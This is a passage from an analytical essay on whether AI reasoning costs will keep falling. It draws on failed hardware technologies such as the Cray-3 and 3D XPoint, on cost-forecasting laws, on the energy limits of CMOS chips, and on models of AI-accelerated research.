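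If silicon machines double in speed every two years, they erase a threefold lead in a little over three years, and the Cray-3 took eight. Norris Parker Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, describes how Cray's company had to buy its own chip factory and then spent more time learning to make enough working chips from the brittle material. The machine's parts were so small and tightly packed that robots had to assemble them. Cray Research, which Cray had left, released its C90 at about the same time, with similar performance.

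In December 1991, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory canceled the only order for the Cray-3. Work on the machine had already cost more than $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. The machine's developer continued for another three years, and the total probably reached about $300 million. The company lent one machine to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1993 but never sold any, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 1995.

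Gallium arsenide was only one of the reasons. The end of the Cold War had reduced government demand, and customers could link many cheap microprocessors instead of buying Cray's machine. A processor in a linked system cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, compared with a couple of million in Cray's.

The manufacturing problems show why established technologies are hard to replace. Silicon chipmakers shared suppliers, equipment and experience, and spread their costs over huge numbers of chips, while Cray's company expected to sell about a dozen machines. In *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (Los Angeles Times, 1995), the computer designer Gordon Bell said of working outside the established technology, "You have to make all the inventions yourself and fund them yourself." Even the Cray-3 used silicon chips for its main memory.

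### 3D XPoint memory

Computers have long had a gap between DRAM, which is fast but loses its data when the power goes off, and flash storage, which keeps data but is much slower. In July 2015, Intel and the memory maker Micron announced 3D XPoint, a technology meant to fill that gap. Intel (2015) said it was up to 1,000 times faster than flash and ten times denser than DRAM, and would be affordable.

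Each memory cell sat where two wires crossed. The voltage across the wires selected the cell, so it needed no transistor of its own. Manufacturers could also stack the cells in layers, and the first chips had two layers.

Intel sold the memory as Optane, first in storage drives and from 2019 in modules that fitted into memory slots. The connection between drives and processors was too slow to use the memory's full speed, so few customers paid extra for the drives. The modules were faster but still slower than DRAM, so they had to be cheaper to attract buyers. But *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business* (Ryan Smith, 2022) reports that they were about as expensive as DRAM, and that each bit cost more to make than a bit of flash.

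TechTarget's *Understand the Intel Optane shutdown* attributes the failure mainly to low production volume. Flash had also been expensive at low volume. A flash chip was always about half the size of a DRAM chip with the same capacity, but flash did not become cheaper than DRAM until 2004, when its production reached about a third of DRAM's. 3D XPoint needed high volume to become cheap, but customers would not buy that much until the price fell. Intel sold it at a loss to build the volume but never reached the level it needed.

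Micron lost $400 million on 3D XPoint memory in a year and gave up in 2021, as Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Memory Fab and Cease Further Development* reported. Intel followed in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock. The research firm Objective Analysis estimates that Intel lost more than $7 billion in all. Intel might have sold more modules if they had worked with competitors' processors, but it wanted to give its own processors an advantage. Lower prices would also have increased sales, but TechTarget thinks they would have increased Intel's losses.

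### Do the failures refute the claim?

Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide don't directly contradict Kurzweil's claim that a successor takes over when the old paradigm reaches its limit. Silicon had not reached its limit when they competed with it, and the growth in computing continued without them.

But they do make the claim harder to use for forecasting. IBM began its project partly because silicon seemed likely to overheat, and experts similarly misjudged the limits of optical lithography. If people can identify a limit only after a successor has taken over, they can use the claim to explain past changes but not to predict when the next one will come.

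3D XPoint is somewhat stronger evidence against it. Processors were already waiting for memory, so the problem was real and widely recognized. Intel had a working product and billions of dollars to spend but could not find enough customers at the prices it charged. Most customers kept buying DRAM and flash because they were good enough, even though neither filled the gap.

Besides these three, IBM also abandoned the cryotron, the tunnel diode and the parametric amplifier, and the industry gave up on X-ray and 157 nm lithography. That makes eight abandoned technologies, as many as there are cases in the table. We can't calculate a success rate from these counts, because nobody has a complete list of successes or failures, and failures are less likely to leave a record.

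A list drawn up in advance is a fairer test, and Kurzweil made one in 2001. He named nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, crystalline computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as technologies that could continue the trend. Twenty-five years later, only three-dimensional silicon is in wide use, mostly in memory. In a later essay, Kurzweil wrote that three-dimensional molecular computing would arrive "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out." Molecular computing has not replaced silicon, but silicon has also lasted longer than he expected.

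An abandoned technology can become attractive again if the established one stalls. Mody reports that interest in Josephson computing revived as Moore's law slowed. Similarly, a cheaper but slower alternative to DRAM would probably have sold better in 2026, when memory prices rose several-fold, than it did in 2022.

### How the AI cases differ

Data on hardware prices cover many decades and several changes of technology, while Roodman's detailed data on the price of AI reasoning cover only three years. Language models have gone through one major change of design since the mid-2010s, from LSTMs to transformers, and one change is little evidence of whether a successor will appear if transformers reach a limit.

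Similar estimates from such short records don't necessarily confirm one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, compares three such estimates. The first implies a halving time of 8 months for the computation needed to train a model. The second, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, implies 6 months. The third, from Gundlach and colleagues, implies 7.5 months for the cost of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

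*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar rates for training and running models as agreement and pools them. But the estimate for running models, a 3.2-fold gain a year, has a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.8, which is a halving time of four to 19 months. That range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any plausible estimate for training.

AI gains depend on a different kind of scale than hardware gains do. A hardware component usually becomes cheaper as manufacturers make more of it, and 3D XPoint needed that kind of scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of a single training run, so part of the yearly gain in AI efficiency would disappear if training budgets stopped growing.

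Competition has a large effect on AI prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices of models scoring between 40 and 60 percent on GPQA Diamond fell suddenly, but not among open-weight models. They suspect that competition, not better technology, caused the drop.

The estimated threefold yearly gain from better models and software also applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, and adjusting for cheaper hardware left no measurable improvement. Prices may have fallen more slowly across the whole market because many developers were trying to improve something else, such as the speed of answers.

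Companies can cut their profit margins only so far. If a provider charges six times what an answer costs to produce, competition can lower the price sixfold before the provider starts to lose money. Hardware prices include profit margins too, but changes in those margins matter less over a long record. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold cut would account for 6 percent of the fall in the price of computation between 1850 and 2006, but 23 percent of the fall if prices dropped 13-fold a year for three years.

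## Projecting AI reasoning costs

Looking at how well similar projections have worked for other products, from transistors to beer, helps us judge how far ahead we can project AI prices from their three-year record.

### How well past trends predict costs

Two simple rules describe how technologies become cheaper. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, has it fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, because manufacturers learn from making things. If p is the cost, t the time and x the total number of units made so far, the rules are

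Moore's law: p = a × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: p = b × x^(−w)

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. The researchers fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

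Wright's law and Moore's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = w × g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly, which could happen with AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows by 49 percent. If Wright's law explains the second trend, its exponent w is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5, or 0.435, and each doubling of production cuts the cost of computation by 26 percent. If production then grew only 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict 19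 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, while Moore's law would still predict 49 percent. Data from a period of steady growth can't show which law is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how wrong cost forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each period by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They forecast by starting from the latest cost and extending the average past change.

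The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive, and because past shocks distorted the estimate of the trend. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, the error in the logarithm of the cost after t periods has a variance of

K² × (t + t²/m)

where m is the number of past changes in the data. The t comes from new shocks. The t²/m comes from the misjudged trend, whose effect grows with every period.

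With 20 quarterly changes of data, a forecast four quarters ahead has an error variance of (4 + 16/20)K², or 4.8K². A forecast 20 quarters ahead has an error variance of (20 + 400/20)K², or 40K². The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it rises from 2.2K to 6.3K. Uncertainty about the trend accounts for a sixth of the variance after one year and half of it after five. Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same data, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of quarterly changes. With 20 changes, that is a 12 percent increase.

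Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. Extending one of their two fitted curves to a price that falls 13-fold a year gives a typical shock size, K, of about 0.5 a quarter. With that K, the 95 percent range around a forecast is a factor of 10 in either direction after one year and 750 after five. A forecast of a 13-fold fall next year would therefore be compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 130-fold. This value of K is a rough guess, because it extends the curve far beyond their data, in which even the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, became only 2.3-fold cheaper a year. Their other curve would give a K twice as large.

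The formula was tested with 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because shocks in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction. Over the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

The tests cover technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had no clear downward trend, including nuclear power and crude oil. A product that fails within a few years, as 3D XPoint did, is also unlikely to have a long enough record to be included. The risk that a young trend will break is therefore probably higher than these ranges suggest.

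### How much more efficient chips can become

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and by a principle that Rolf Landauer published in 1961, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

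Ordinary chips can't get close to this. A transistor needs much more energy to hold a bit reliably against random thermal motion, and one arithmetic operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a practical limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology used in nearly all current processors. They assumed that a 4-bit operation requires switching 30 to 3,000 transistors, each losing roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and that the voltage in the wires could fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction.

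Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The energy a multiplication takes grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length in bits, so Ho and colleagues counted each 16-bit operation as sixteen 4-bit operations. By that measure, CMOS chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100.

Chips have used little of that room for improvement since. Nvidia lists its 2026 Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion 16-bit or 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the chip's power draw at about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

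| | H100 | Rubin | Possible further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per joule | 1.4 trillion | 1.7–2.2 trillion | 130- to 170-fold |
| 4-bit operations per joule | not supported | 15–19 trillion | 240- to 310-fold |

The second row leaves more room because Rubin does 4-bit operations only about nine times as fast as 16-bit ones, not 16 times.

If chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in 15 to 17 years. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, Epoch's other figure, they would take 19 to 22 years. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of five, these dates shift by about five or six years. The limit is therefore unlikely to stop progress before the late 2030s.

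Progress may slow well before then. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 after about four years, a gain of 5 to 12 percent a year. Designers gained much more efficiency by using shorter numbers, but they can't shorten them much further. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for CMOS than Ho and colleagues, around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. But Rubin's 4-bit operations already use only 52 to 66 femtojoules, so that floor can't apply to them.

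Arithmetic also accounts for only part of the energy used. In Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules), more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* warns that peak operations per watt therefore don't predict the energy needed to serve customers. Nvidia says that its Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on one reasoning workload. That is the company's figure for a favorable case, but better memory and networking could raise output much more than peak arithmetic suggests.

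Energy has a small effect on prices for now. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip cost a tenth as much and used the same power, electricity would make up half the total cost, and further cuts in the chip's price would save much less.

### Alternatives to ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover some other ways of computing. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it avoids erasing bits and Landauer's minimum does not apply. To recover the energy in its circuits, it has to charge and discharge them gradually, which makes them slower. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives AMD's Piledriver processors of 2012 as a commercial example of a related technique. They recycled energy in the circuit that distributes the clock signal, though their logic was still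 irreversible. The recycling cut total energy use by 24 percent, which makes a chip 1.3 times as efficient. That is less than a year's progress at Epoch's rate.

In-memory computing reduces data movement. In one design, the chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a cell where two wires cross. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. These sums are the product of the weight matrix and the inputs, computed without moving the weights. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) finds that such chips improve efficiency, but so far in systems of modest size.

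Optical computing uses light, which can carry data without charging a wire. Data centers already connect machines with optical fiber, but their processors still calculate electronically. An optical processor would have to convert its results into electrical form to store them in ordinary memory, and the conversion would use some of the energy saved by computing with light.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by calculating mainly when signals arrive. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that neuromorphic chips built from digital CMOS circuits face the same physical limits as other CMOS chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain may be about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware. This suggests that much more efficient computers are physically possible, though the figure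 depends on what counts as an operation in a brain.

Integrated circuits took about ten years to get from first demonstration to wide use, and EUV lithography took 33. A device that works only in a laboratory in 2026 is therefore unlikely to affect the price of AI reasoning within five years.

### What a $1,000 task could cost

The table projects the price of a task that an AI system can do today for $1,000. The task and the required quality stay the same, so the table doesn't show the cost of the hardest work that future systems will attempt.

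| Scenario | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gains only, 1.49-fold a year | $671 | $302 | $136 |
| 3-fold a year | $333 | $37 | $4.12 |
| 13-fold a year | $77 | $0.46 | $0.003 |
| A fall that slows with age | $27 | $0.60 | $0.03 |

The hardware scenario assumes that customers keep using the same model and number of tokens while chips improve at the rate Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. Epoch's range of 36 to 66 percent a year gives a price of $79 to $215 after five years. The central rate of 49 percent a year matches the longer-term improvement from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, which gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Expensive memory or slower growth in chip production could break this trend. If growth in production slows to 1.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example of Wright's law, the task would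 still cost $414 after five years.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in cost to better models and software, so this scenario holds hardware prices constant. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also includes hardware progress. It multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by 1.5 from hardware and projects that the cost of a fixed workload will fall at least fourfold a year. If the cost fell fourfold each year, the $1,000 task would cost about $1 after five years.

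The threefold gain would shrink if developers reached the smallest model that can do the task. Suppose today's model uses 200 billion weights for each token, and no model that uses fewer than 10 billion can do the task. Smaller models could then cut the cost by a factor of 20 at most. If all the savings came from shrinking the model, a threefold yearly fall would end after 2.7 years, and the price would stay at $50 instead of reaching $4. Shorter reasoning and better software could still lower the price.

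Small models are still improving. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that the accuracy per joule of models run on personal devices rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0, or 2.3 a year, and better chips a factor of 5.9. Chips contributed so much partly because newer ones finish each query faster as well as drawing less power. The tests ran one query at a time, so data centers that serve many users at once may gain less.

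The 13-fold scenario extends Roodman's average since 2023, and its five-year price looks very hard to reach. At the $40 that GPT-6.2 Astra charges per million output tokens, $1,000 buys 25 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, generating them takes 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even at Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency, that uses nearly 0.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a little under one cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The projected price is $0.003, which also has to cover the chips and everything else. To reach it, providers would need some combination of much smaller models, far fewer tokens and more efficient chips.

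The last scenario uses the slowdown that Roodman and Bye measured over an ability's first two years, then assumes the price keeps falling 4.7-fold a year. If the decline instead kept slowing in the same proportion, the task would cost about $0.27 after five years, ten times as much as in the table.

This pattern applies to new abilities. If models have already been able to do the task for two years, its price falls more slowly from the start, and the task costs $213 after one year and $0.44 after five. The fast early decline also seems to depend on competition, so it may not happen if only one company has a model that can do the task.

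When several providers compete to offer a new ability, the slowing scenario is the most plausible of the four for the first two years, because prices for such abilities have followed that pattern in the past. After that, a three- to fivefold yearly fall in price is easier to defend than a 13-fold fall.

### Could AI research done by AI speed this up?

Developers have a strong reason to keep improving efficiency. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) models a model's reducible loss as proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.063. Halving that loss takes about 60,000 times as much computation, so progress soon becomes unaffordable unless computation keeps getting cheaper. Lu compares the need for repeated efficiency gains to Moore's law, but that need does not guarantee that developers will achieve them.

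AI systems can already do some of the work of making AI cheaper to run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, helped cut OpenAI's serving costs. But METR's November results suggest that AI systems are better at optimizing programs than at work that requires judgment, so people may still have to decide which research is worth doing.

AI help in finding more efficient algorithms could raise the rate of progress once, or it could make progress keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the conditions for this continued acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find further improvements. But each improvement can make the next one harder to find.

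Suppose a 10 percent gain in efficiency raises the number of improvements found each year by 4 percent because researchers can build on earlier work, and by another 5 percent because AI systems become better at research. The number of new improvements then rises by 9 percent while efficiency has risen by 10 percent, so the percentage growth rate falls. The growth rate rises only if the two effects add up to more than 10 percent.

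Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents became available, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. That figure appears to be rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. But shortages of data, human judgment or chips for experiments could weaken the effect.

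*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model and reaches a less certain result. The model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research AI produces per unit of computation. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can't do some essential tasks, human researchers become the bottleneck. If AI can do nearly everything but needs a lot of computation, a fixed number of chips can't run enough automated researchers.

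In this model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort brings more than one doubling in both capability and efficiency. The estimate is 3.45 doublings for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

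The result therefore depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run, which is also what cost forecasters try to predict. METR's latest finding is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Using that figure instead of the model's four to seven months would raise the estimate for capability, but it would do little to settle the result because efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. The model also leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, and that need could make acceleration harder.

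Genewein and colleagues think AI progress might continue to accelerate, but they expect practical limits to slow it eventually and say nobody knows when. They also say costs could fall more slowly than their fourfold projection if much useful work requires larger models, or if companies use a large share of new computing capacity for AI research instead of serving customers.

Even a limited speed-up in research would lower costs substantially. If AI doubled the pace of research on models and software, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the $1,000 task would cost about 2 cents after five years instead of $4. The evidence so far supports some increase in pace, but it doesn't justify assuming a self-sustaining acceleration in a cost forecast.
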